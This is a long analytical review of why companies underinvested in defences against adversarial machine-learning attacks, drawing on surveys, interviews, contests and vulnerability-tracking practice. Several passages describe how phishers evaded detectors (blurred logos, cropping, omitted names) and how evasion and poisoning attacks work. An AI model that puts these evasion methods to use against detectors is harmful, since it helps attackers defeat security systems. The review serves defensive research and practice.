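| The company already has a defence | 5 | 4 |
| A person checks the data | 5 | – |
| The attack is too hard to carry out | 3 | 3 |

Many of the answers about poisoning are quite convincing. One respondent's organisation got its training data from clinical studies it ran itself, so outsiders had little chance to interfere. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a later study of how companies use AI, also suggests that practitioners' low concern may reflect a small attack surface, because companies give outsiders little access to their models.

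The same argument works less well for evasion, which requires access only to the inputs the system is meant to receive. One respondent, who worked with podcasts, reasoned that an attacker would have to corrupt the audio at several distributors at once, overlooking that the podcast's maker could alter it before any distributor received it. Some respondents thought evasion mattered but saw it as a quality problem. One suggested it might be "a case of overfitting", meaning the model had learned its training examples too closely.

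Doubts about motive are harder to assess, because practitioners applied them so unevenly. Bieringer and colleagues heard them from about half of their participants when the subject was machine learning, but noticed none about ordinary attacks. One participant, who worked on image recognition, worried about the server's passwords because "anybody can reverse-engineer or sniff it", and didn't ask who would want to. The company also let members of the public upload pictures, and some might try to get around its rules, but the team had not seen much of that yet, "so it's not really a concern, poisoning". Waiting for evidence may be sensible, but this person didn't apply the same standard to passwords, perhaps just because everyone has heard of stolen passwords.

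Other practitioners thought the problem belonged to somebody else. Four of the 15 pointed to their clients or to other teams. A customer of a machine-learning service told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms, and a respondent to Boenisch and colleagues who used Google's and Amazon's clouds hoped that "their default security support is enough". In that survey, some respondents at companies of every size said that nobody was responsible for the security of the models, although in most cases somebody was.

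Companies still rely on suppliers. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about trustworthy AI in general, and ten described having to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Even a provider that hardens its own service cannot know whether a customer has let the public write the training data.

### Did worried companies have more defences?

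In the survey of 139 respondents, those who saw a higher risk of an attack in the next year tended to work at organisations with more security measures. This was the most direct statistical link between perception and defence. Grosse and colleagues tested whether four factors predicted the number of measures: the number of circumventions the respondent had experienced, the respondent's rating of that risk, the organisation's progress in using machine learning (its "AI maturity") and its number of employees.

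They used ordinal regression, which suits a count like this because it does not assume that going from zero measures to one is the same size of step as going from six to seven. The usual form of the model, with the coefficients that the team found, is

P(M ≤ j) = F(c_j − 0.18 × exposure − 0.20 × risk − 0.15 × maturity − 0.01 × size)

where M is the number of measures, c_j is a cut-off for each possible number j, and F turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive coefficient means that as the factor rises, an organisation becomes less likely to have j measures or fewer, so it tends to have more. An organisation whose respondent rated the risk at 5 out of 5 would thus tend to have more measures than one with a rating of 1, all else being equal.

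Exposure (p = 0.012), estimated risk (p = 0.013) and maturity (p = 0.004) all predicted the number of defensive measures. A p-value of 0.012 means that if exposure had no connection with defences, a coefficient at least this far from zero would appear in about 12 of 1,000 samples. The researchers tested more than two dozen relationships in the survey, so one or two would probably have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, but three strong results in a single model are unlikely to be due to chance. Company size did not predict the number of measures (p = 0.87). This is consistent with the finding by Boenisch and colleagues that people at large companies were no more aware of the attacks than people at small ones, but less so with the Microsoft interviews, in which the six organisations ready to assign staff were all either large or part of government.

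The result is good evidence that companies' defences were not random or purely for show, but weaker evidence about adversarial attacks in particular. "Exposure" included every circumvention that respondents reported, and most of the clearly described ones were not attacks on models. The count of measures is also so broad that a company could score highly without having changed any model. The regression mostly shows that companies that had run into trouble, or expected it, took more precautions of all kinds.

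Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a company that starts security testing will find weaknesses, and its staff may then rate the risk higher. Maturity could work in either direction too, because a model that has been in production for years has had more time to attract attackers and to accumulate paperwork. And because a single person reported both the risk and the measures, someone keen on security may have noticed more of each.

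Knowledge shows a similar but weaker pattern. Respondents who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning reported an average of 3.45 measures, against 2.72 for the others. Grosse and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0024 in their main text but 0.05 in their appendix. The test statistic in the appendix is consistent with 0.05, so the difference is borderline significant. Grosse and colleagues call the link between knowledge and concern a chicken-and-egg problem, because people who worry about a threat also read about it.

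This seems to conflict with the earlier survey, in which people who called security important knew no more than anyone else, but the questions were different. To rate their own risk over the next 12 months, people had to think at least a little about their own systems. Their ratings are therefore much better evidence of whether a company underestimated the threat than general statements that security matters.

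### Surveys from 2024 to 2026

Kakkad and colleagues published their study in 2026, but it offers little evidence about that year. They recruited 12 professionals through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for university alumni, and each filled in a ten-minute questionnaire. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. The vulnerabilities participants described ranged from leaks of private data to the reverse engineering of embedded devices.

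Kakkad and colleagues compared 12 participants' backgrounds with their concern about attacks on machine learning, using Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples. Education and work experience in security were both associated with greater concern (p-values of 0.017 and 0.035), while education and experience in machine learning were not significantly associated with it (0.101 and 0.056). With so few participants, one different answer might have changed some of these results, and 0.056 is hardly different from 0.035. Still, it is plausible that people learn to think about attackers from security work and not from building models, and the high ratings from IT security companies in the survey of 139 suggest the same.

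Larger surveys have since asked about the security of AI, though in much broader terms. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* for 2026 reports that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. Forty per cent review their tools periodically, 24% do so once, and about a third have no process. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included senior executives, academics and public-sector security leaders. They are hardly typical of business as a whole. The Forum produced the report with Accenture, as TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks* notes, and Accenture sells security consulting.

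Official British figures, which have no such commercial interest behind them, are much lower. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* (2024) found that 47% of businesses using AI had no security practices specifically for AI and a further 13% were unsure, so at most 40% had any. The survey covered 350 businesses by telephone, in seven sectors chosen partly because they were likely to use AI, according to Stedman, of the research firm that ran it. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology carried out its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) between August and December 2025. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, about a third of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of that group had practices or processes to manage the risks.

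The later survey included businesses that were only considering AI and was not limited to sectors where AI was common, so the 40% and 24% figures do not show a decline. The 24% is also consistent with the Forum's 64%, because the later survey included small businesses while the Forum's figure describes large organisations. The rise from 37% to 64% is the only year-on-year comparison among these figures, and it probably reflects a real change among large organisations, even if the respondents were not the same people each year.

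It is unclear how much of that change concerns poisoning or evasion, because a company can truthfully report a process for assessing AI tools even if it only checks where a chatbot's supplier stores customer data. Most British businesses that use AI buy it ready-made. In the 2024 survey, only about one in five businesses that used machine learning had developed it in-house. The others don't own the training data or the model, so the most they can do about poisoning is ask the supplier.

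## Why did published attacks look unrealistic to security staff?

Academic researchers spent years on images altered too slightly for anyone to notice, yet only two of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft interviews named adversarial examples as the attack that would affect them most. This may be because the attackers in the papers behaved very differently from the ones security staff met at work. Researchers themselves complained about this difference, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sets out the complaint at length. Four of the five researchers who wrote it worked at Google, including Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to start the research on images.

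### Attackers with no reason to be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences followed the same rules. The attacker receives an input x picked at random, with the correct label y, and may add a change δ. The aim is to

maximise L(x + δ, y) while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L measures how wrong the model is, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is a fixed limit, often a small one. A defence does well if few random test images can be pushed into an error within that limit.

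Gilmer and colleagues then asked what real attackers are free to send, and looked for a product or service to fit each answer.

| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone else's input, with a change nobody could notice | none found |
| Someone else's input, with any change that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to a bystander | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
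| Anything that carries the attacker's content | spam, malware |
| Anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who pirate sports broadcasts crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Subtlety can still help an attacker, who may be able to deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But if a subtle change fails, the attacker can try a bigger one.

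The most common example in these papers was a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Such a sign takes effort and expertise to make, and may not fool the model in the car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that anyone can knock the sign over, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones. Another paper's example was a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. A teller who looked at the cheque would reverse the payment, so a criminal might well prefer an ordinary forgery that would also fool the teller.

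An attacker can even leave the inputs alone and keep trying ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Many of the published defences made this easier, because they lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this mattered. In his view, a security team should care less about how many errors a model makes than about whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. He thought the right trade-off depended on how often attackers turn up. Suppose they send a share p of all inputs, and a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a but raises it on attacked ones by b. If all errors are equally costly, the defence is worth having when

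p × b > (1 − p) × a, or p > a / (a + b)

In one comparison of three image models, the better of two defences broke even when 7.1% of inputs were hostile. The other defence was never the best choice, whatever the share of hostile inputs. A spam filter's inputs may easily exceed 7.1% hostile, but few other models' inputs do.

Gilmer and colleagues exempted earlier work on spam and malware from their criticism because that work had started from real attackers. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues still found it unclear how the standard rules applied to deployed systems.

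### The tricks phishers used

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from imagined cases. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. Their team included staff from Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence.

Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) began by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. "Evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides presenting the work, they say they could not find any incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. Two keyword searches are weak evidence, though, because the database contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

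They then got records from a security company's phishing detector, a set of models that examine pictures of web pages for logos, login forms and similar features. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those that imitated the 40 most targeted sites, it was uncertain about 9,174 and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because they showed a new logo.

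The 100 pages used simple tricks, often several at once. Attackers altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20 and left out the name on 16. Phishers had used tricks like these against text-reading software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that any of the pages came from gradient calculations, but acknowledged that they could be certain only by asking the attacker.

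The sample would also miss the kind of attack that Biggio and Roli recommend studying, in which a page is designed to make the detector classify it as harmless with maximum confidence. Such a page would never reach the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more advanced.

Facebook's spam defences help explain why attackers might not bother with the methods in the papers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers. The first looks for automated traffic, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. Only the fourth examines the content, using the deep networks that researchers usually attack. A black-box attack that sends thousands of queries in a short time would probably fail at the first layer. Blocked spammers can't tell which layer caught them, and the same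 post may get a different response the next time. Someone who posts rarely and imitates a normal user could still get through. Facebook can tolerate this because a single spam post earns so little that few spammers could profit from such care.

A contest in 2021 gave a rare view of the attackers' side. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, whose scores they could see, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had sent: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982. The first- and third-placed teams relied only on their expertise in how web pages work, while the fourth-placed team probably automated its attack.

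Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, but that would be misleading for this contest. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners, two researchers from Kaspersky, finished on day 42, the last day, after watching the other scores. They had first considered building a copy of the detectors and attacking that, a common method in papers, but it would have taken too many queries to win. The contest rules therefore favoured expertise over the academic method. A criminal who wanted to save time might have attacked a copy instead.

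Simple attacks also worked against defenders who expected them. In a malware contest the year before, the winning defence included a layer to catch attackers who probed it with queries, and it stopped 77% of the malware contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their files past every detector, using a simple, well-known disguise.

### Why researchers kept to standard test collections

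Apruzzese and colleagues also examined the research published at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, although many companies use other methods. Images featured in 63%, and malware, phishing or intrusion detection in only 5%. One in five tested a real system. The share using images fell from over three-quarters in 2019 to about half in 2021. They left out machine-learning conferences, where much of the work on images appeared, so their figures may understate how common such work was.

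Only three of the 88 papers gave a price for an attack. One attack needed a projector, which could cost a few hundred dollars, and the other two needed a few dollars' worth of queries. These prices are low, but none included the attacker's time. A security manager would have had little data for comparing these attacks with phishing or stolen passwords.

In July 2022, 24 researchers from universities and companies discussed the problem at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. In the seminar's report, *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, one working group blamed practitioners' lack of interest on the research, because most papers tested attacks on standard image collections, some of them decades old, that had little to do with real systems. The many papers showing successful attacks on image recognition may have exaggerated the problem there, while researchers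 neglected areas such as finance that might attract more criminals.

The group thought researchers had good reasons to avoid real products. Most commercial systems are closed, so a researcher whose attack succeeds can't tell whether the model or another component failed. Testing without the owner's consent can lead to legal trouble, and getting consent can take months and require a non-disclosure agreement. The company may also update the system before the experiment ends.

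Researchers also gain little academically from attacking real products. The group listed four papers that did so, including one on Google's phishing filter, and none had reached 60 citations by July 2022. Once a company fixes the flaw, nobody else can repeat the experiment or try to improve on it. An old collection of images is free and never changes, so researchers can compare each new result with earlier ones. In a separate talk, Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor said that the leading work on poisoning rested on unrealistic assumptions or did not scale to production systems, and they blamed the pressure to publish.

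A second working group tried to agree on how to measure the resources an attack requires. It settled on the number of queries, because other resources were too hard to quantify. By the end of the year, two of the group's members, David Freeman of Facebook and Kevin Roundy of NortonLifeLock, had co-written the paper that used the phishing contest to show how misleading query counts can be.

Some researchers described a realistic setting, but the details of their attacks were implausible. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined a 2023 paper in which a doctor or nurse evades a model that detects improper access to patient records. The attacker needs to know the model's internals and at least part of the hospital's access log. The log had about 82,500 entries a week, so knowing 30% of it meant knowing about 24,700 entries. A doctor who saw 20 patients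 a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 entries. Somebody in the IT department might know the rest, but that person could bypass the model. Eykholt and colleagues say they chose this paper because it was typical.

### How the papers compared with companies' systems

Between April and July 2023, Kathrin Grosse, Lukas Bieringer, Tarek Besold and Alexandre Alahi surveyed 271 people who worked with AI for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked what outsiders could see or change in the respondents' systems, then compared the answers with what six kinds of attack require. All six were possible in at least some companies. White-box evasion was possible against the systems of only 4.1% of respondents, but black-box evasion was possible against those of 34.6%.

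The researchers also compared the number of queries that 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed with the number that respondents' systems allowed:

| Queries | Attacks that needed this many | Respondents whose systems allowed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
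| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

(The remaining 19.1% did not answer.) Companies tended to allow either very few queries or unlimited queries, while most of the attacks needed something in between. The researchers concluded that academics had assumed too much access. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000, so the eight attacks in the middle range would have enough queries on at least 24% of respondents' systems. The mismatch is therefore smaller than it looks in the table.

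The results for poisoning are similar. Of 16 papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to theirs. That seems to support the most common reason for dismissing poisoning in the earlier survey, which was that outsiders could not get at the data. But about four in ten of the respondents who reported no outside access also said that some of their data came from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before the company collected it. Nearly half of all respondents started from a model someone else had trained. The SpamBayes attack of 2008, in which 1% of the training emails were malicious, would have been more realistic than most of the later work.

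Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders less access, so systems that were hard to reach were probably that way because of the company's business and not a plan to keep attackers out. A company that later opens its model to customers could lose that protection without anyone noticing. The survey relied on what practitioners knew about their own systems, so it may have missed ways an attacker could reach them.

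### The case for assuming the worst

Researchers had a good reason to study attackers more capable than any they had seen. A defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), after getting around seven of nine recently published defences. If S is the set of changes an attacker may make, then

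accuracy under the worst change in S ≤ accuracy under any attack that stays within S

A model that withstands the worst change in S will withstand every attacker limited to S, whether that attacker uses gradients, trial and error or luck. Gradients are a quick way to search for the worst change. The fact that criminals don't use gradients would be weak evidence about whether the errors exist or whether criminals could find them another way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about its own gradient-based attack. An attacker could instead try changes at random, keep the best one and repeat.

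This argument justifies using gradients, but not the small limit ε. The guarantee covers only changes within S, and Gilmer and colleagues showed that changes outside S can easily defeat a defended model. They tested the best defence then known for a standard collection of handwritten digits, one that other researchers had repeatedly failed to break under the usual rules. When they changed only the background and left each digit readable, the model got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, typically within six tries.

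A defence tested against gradient-based attacks still helps if attackers use cruder methods to look for the same errors, but it may not help at all if they make changes that the tests never covered. The phishing pages with no logo or company name look more like the second case, since removing a logo is not a small change.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge. But they argue that companies have to pay for defences and deal with common threats first, so researchers should estimate the costs for both attackers and defenders. They also say that real attackers do evade machine-learning systems, with some success. An attacker who blurs the logo on a phishing page can still steal a customer's password without calculating a gradient.

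### Did the mismatch put practitioners off?

Eykholt and colleagues say unrealistic scenarios made the threat hard for practitioners to accept. According to *SpacePhish* (2022), neglecting costs made it impossible to estimate the real threat, which led to a lack of secure systems. These are researchers' opinions about practitioners. The clearest statement from practitioners themselves is a public Twitter exchange from July 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues reprint.

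Adversarial examples were not the first concern at the security company Sophos. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of its AI team, said researchers pictured a malware detector as a single model, while a real one had many parts. Konstantin Berlin, who led the team, added that plenty of more common attacks already got past detection, and asked "why prioritize this one?" He argued that a criminal business could cheaply calculate the change needed to fool a detector, but would find it expensive to build a tool that produced many different attacks with no telltale pattern. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

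Battista Biggio replied that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that some designs, such as deep networks that read a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than people thought. They had never meant to defeat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues believe both sides were right, because Berlin was talking about large-scale attacks and most researchers study subtle ones. The terminology also confused some security staff, who replied, "Are there attacks that are not adversarial?" when the researchers asked whether they tested their systems against adversarial attacks.

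The Sophos team had read the research and rejected one technique for reasons it could explain, but it did not dismiss evasion, which it dealt with every day. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion about systems that detect network intrusions. It calls most defences against gradient-based attacks poor value for these systems, but says the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

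Outside security companies, there is little sign that unrealistic papers were the problem. Many of the practitioners in the earlier surveys knew too little about the research to have been put off by it. Few of the 139 respondents dismissed poisoning or evasion as too hard to carry out. Those who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning were more worried than the others. If the research made the threat look far-fetched, one would expect them to be less worried. Worried people may have been more likely to take the course, but it did not reassure them.

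The mismatch probably did more harm by leaving practitioners without useful information. An engineer who wanted money to protect a fraud detector in 2021 could have cited dozens of papers on altered images, but very few on fraud and almost none that included the cost of an attack.

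## What inside companies kept defences from being built?

An engineer who found a convincing paper would still have needed time, money and a manager's agreement to build a defence. Jaron Mink, Harjot Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* to find out what got in the way. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

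The team recruited participants through Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, and paid them $89 each. The advert did not mention security, so this study was less likely than the earlier ones to attract people who already cared about it. The participants were fairly inexperienced, since 15 of the 21 had worked in the field for four years or less, and freelancers may know less than permanent staff about who is responsible for what. Mink and colleagues set out to identify what kinds of obstacle exist but did not measure how common each one is, and they warn against generalising.

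### What practitioners had to learn

Researchers publish far more about machine learning than anyone can follow, so participants mostly learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required. Almost none of these covered attacks on models. Clients and managers often set the requirements for projects, and participants doubted that these people knew about such attacks. Only one participant, a defence contractor, remembered being assigned a task that took attacks into account. The contractor saw attacks "all the time" but still had to convince data suppliers that they were real.

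Compliance courses covered topics such as passwords and phishing. One participant earned extra certificates "to convince the big clients", but Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning that a client could have demanded. Three participants had encountered the subject at university, and each could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had come across it in podcasts and blogs, which also focused on attacks. The defence contractor guessed that one practitioner in ten could read the academic papers.

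Participants could get little help from colleagues, because only the defence contractor worked with anyone who specialised in the security of machine learning. Another participant's company held lunchtime talks to spread ideas between teams, but the participant said none had dealt with security.

Some participants had assumed there was nothing to learn. One considered "computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields". Several became curious once the interviewers explained the attacks, so their first obstacle was ignorance. This was hard to fix from inside the company because the specialists were waiting for clients and managers to ask about attacks they would first have had to hear about from the specialists.

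### Testing without an opponent

Participants routinely measured how accurate a model was before releasing it, but only one tested a model against attack. A common measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of flagged messages that really are spam, and R (recall) is the share of spam that the filter flags. Suppose a test set contains 100 spam messages, and a filter flags 95 of them along with five legitimate ones. P, R and F1 are then all 0.95. If a spammer now adds "meeting" and "thanks" to every pill advert, the filter may miss all of them, but F1 stays at 0.95 because the test set contains no such adverts.

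A few teams came close to testing for attacks without intending to. One data scientist invited colleagues to try any input they liked and promised "a treat if you can break the model". Other participants tried unusual formats, negative numbers and complicated sentences. An honest user could make these mistakes, and a model that handles them all may still fail against someone looking for its weak points.

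None of the 21 monitored a model for attacks once it was in use, and several did no monitoring at all. One compared each month's data with the previous month's, which might reveal crude poisoning but would miss a single altered input. Others waited for clients to complain. Monitoring is still difficult for reasons that have little to do with attackers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practice, lists unclear accountability and the difficulty of connecting tools to existing systems among the unsolved problems.

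Participants who knew about the attacks sometimes pictured the wrong attacker. One, whose company let customers use its models through an online interface, thought adversarial examples "can only happen on the backend of our company", but anyone able to send inputs through that interface could have tried an evasion attack. (Mink and colleagues' slides attribute this remark to a participant who forecast sales, for whom it would have been more reasonable, but the paper is probably right because it describes the company in some detail.) A manager at a bank was "not that concerned" because the security team would be the first line of defence, although clients could query the bank's models directly and perhaps extract private data. Mink and colleagues judged these systems from what participants told them and did not test any.

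### Separate teams and no owner

Poisoning is especially hard to handle when teams work apart. Engineers collect the corrupted data, the best defence may be in training, and the damage appears only when the model is in use. Several data scientists did not know how their data had been collected, and a data engineer knew little about the models it was for. "We just get it from [the client] and then we train," said one participant. Several participants assumed that internal data was safe without knowing whether anyone had protected it.

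This weakens one result of the earlier survey of 139 practitioners. The most common reason given there for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not get at the data, but someone who only trains models may not be able to tell whether that is true.

Security specialists were even more distant from machine-learning teams. The manager at the bank had never worked on a project with the security team and said they lived in "two different sets of worlds". When interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting models, one participant said no one was. Others named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. One said, "It's not my problem, actually." A few took responsibility without being asked, including one who removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right. Only one of the 21 reported having a team dedicated to attacks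 on models.

Unclear ownership affects more than security. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026) identifies 16 obstacles to teamwork at a semiconductor company that builds machine-learning systems, and staff mentioned unclear roles and duties more often than any other. If a company has not decided who handles a model's ordinary errors, it probably has not made anyone responsible for defending the model against attacks.

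### Time, money and accuracy

Participants also expected companies to put other work ahead of defences. One said that tight project schedules left "no time nor energy" to develop any. The defence contractor thought a company would need three or four specialists, at a total cost of millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant thought customers would accept that if an attack might otherwise ruin the project. Another, who built financial models, said that a bank loses money whenever a model loses accuracy and that the security staff would have to adapt.

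Most of these complaints were predictions about what would stop people from building a defence, since only one participant had ever built one. The paper reports no case of a manager rejecting a proposed defence. The interviews are therefore better evidence that companies never reached a decision about defences than that they knew of a serious risk and refused to pay for protection.

That may not have mattered for some of these models. Five of the 21 participants forecast sales, finances or the economy, and few outsiders could have altered the inputs to their models or gained from the errors.

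### A security process built for ordinary software

Large companies already had a routine for catching flaws their developers didn't know about. Siva Kumar and colleagues discuss in the second half of their paper why this routine missed the flaws that adversarial attacks exploit.

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server because of an error in a single line of code. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while security experts worked with developers to fix known flaws. Their methods became the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks applied to a program from design to repair. Siva Kumar and colleagues credit it with a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and a 91% fall between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Other things must have changed between versions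 too. Google, IBM, Facebook and Netflix adopted similar methods, and all 28 organisations in the Microsoft interviews knew of them.

For machine learning, most of the steps had no counterpart in 2020:

| Step | Ordinary software | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of attacks | ATT&CK, a public list of techniques, who uses them and how to detect them | None in general use |
| Secure-coding guidance | Detailed rules for the main programming languages | Very little; only TensorFlow's guidance linked to tools for testing against attacks |
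| Automated checks | Tools that inspect code before release | Libraries that attack a finished model, but seldom as part of the release process |
| Logging | Central records of important events, such as a program starting | No agreement on which events to record |
| Red teams | Standard for critical applications | Facebook had the first |
| Tracking | A number and a severity score for each flaw | No agreed score and no way to scan for known flaws |
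| Incident response | Disconnect the infected machine | Hard to isolate a model on which other systems rely |
| Repair | Regular patches | No guidelines, and no sure way to check that a repaired model is safe |

The gaps made each other worse. An analyst who has no catalogue of attacks cannot tell developers which events to log, and without logs an attack sets off no alarm. The security team then has no incidents to show a manager who asks whether the problem is real.

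Red teams mattered because they helped companies judge how likely an attack was. Siva Kumar and colleagues informally describe risk as a combination of an attack's impact and its likelihood. Developers can estimate the impact by thinking through what would happen if the model failed, but somebody has to try the attack to judge its likelihood. Without such tests, both the practitioners who said no attacker would bother and those who disagreed were guessing.

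Some gaps would have been fairly easy to fill, since a catalogue or a log requires no new theory. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that even imperfect guidance would help. In conventional software, programmers may use an outdated random-number generator to label processes inside a computer, but not to protect secrets. A company could similarly require extra protection only for models whose errors would do serious harm. Repairing a deployed model was much harder. Microsoft could switch off its chatbot Tay, but a manufacturer cannot easily switch off a model inside every device it has sold. Retraining might not help either, because adversarial examples that fool the old model often fool the new one too.

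The existing process protected models against ordinary break-ins. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) wrote that one lesson of a red-team exercise at Microsoft was that access control and permissions were still the most important safeguards for machine-learning systems. These safeguards don't stop someone who uses the system as intended but sends it a harmful input. Outside security products, Anderson found little awareness of such weaknesses and rated the level of protection "nearly zero".

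### Relying on suppliers

Of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft interviews, 26 had a supplier to rely on. Sixteen built models with free libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and 10 bought machine learning as a cloud service. The other two started from scratch. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that security analysts assumed the libraries were already hardened against attack because they were used to ordinary software, where a library from Google or Facebook has usually been through heavy security testing.

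The assumption was half right, in that suppliers did fix ordinary bugs in their libraries. But a model trained with a bug-free library can still be fooled by an altered input, because the weakness lies in what the model has learned. The library's makers never see the customer's data or the finished model. A cloud provider can do more, such as limiting the number of queries, but it may not know which errors would hurt the customer most.

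Many of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed would also have looked to their suppliers first for defences. One would have looked for a ready-made Python package and another for a function in Google's cloud. None knew of the existing free tools for testing and protecting models. The makers of the popular libraries could therefore probably have reached more people by including such tools than researchers could by publishing another paper.

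People who work with AI still disagree about who is responsible. Some of the professionals whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed were certain that the AI provider was, no matter who had built the various parts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports a consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One expert objected that the vulnerability lies in the whole system, not the model, and that it is difficult to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for their flaws. If the objection is right, a customer who relies on the model's developer for security leaves part of the system unprotected.

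### A flaw with no owner and no patch

Security staff mostly work from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw a number. For example, a scanner finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, looks it up and reports CVE-2017-9788, and someone installs a newer version. Nobody has to think about who might attack or why. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* what would happen if flaws in machine learning got numbers too.

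Three of the four had already tried to write one up in March 2020, when they helped produce a note, VU#425163, for CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. The note covers every neural network trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. According to CERT/CC, an attacker can make such a network give any label by changing an input slightly, which takes from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware.

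The standard form did not fit this flaw well. CERT/CC had not notified any vendors, because the flaw was not specific to one product. It knew of no "specific practical solution" and recommended adversarial training together with ordinary layers of defence. It left the severity score at 0 and the score's components blank.

Spring and colleagues calculated the score as 10.0, the maximum. The scoring system assumes a reasonable worst case, in which someone may be able to attack over a network without a password and without any mistake by the user. The worst case included a crash, because researchers had used stickers on a closed road to make a Tesla change lanes. A program that sorts holiday photos would also score 10.0 if it used the same algorithm, so the score is useless for deciding what to fix first.

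Another difficulty was that nobody owns gradient descent. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm with a known weakness, has a CVE number, but unlike gradient descent it has a published specification and a standards body behind it. Under the CVE rules, a flaw in a method gets a single number if there is no safe way to use the method, and Spring and colleagues concluded that VU#425163 therefore qualified. Several of them and their fellow analysts were still reluctant to assign it a number. Many companies require staff to fix every numbered flaw promptly, and nobody could fix this one. Scanners could not have found it either, because vendors rarely reveal which algorithm a product uses.

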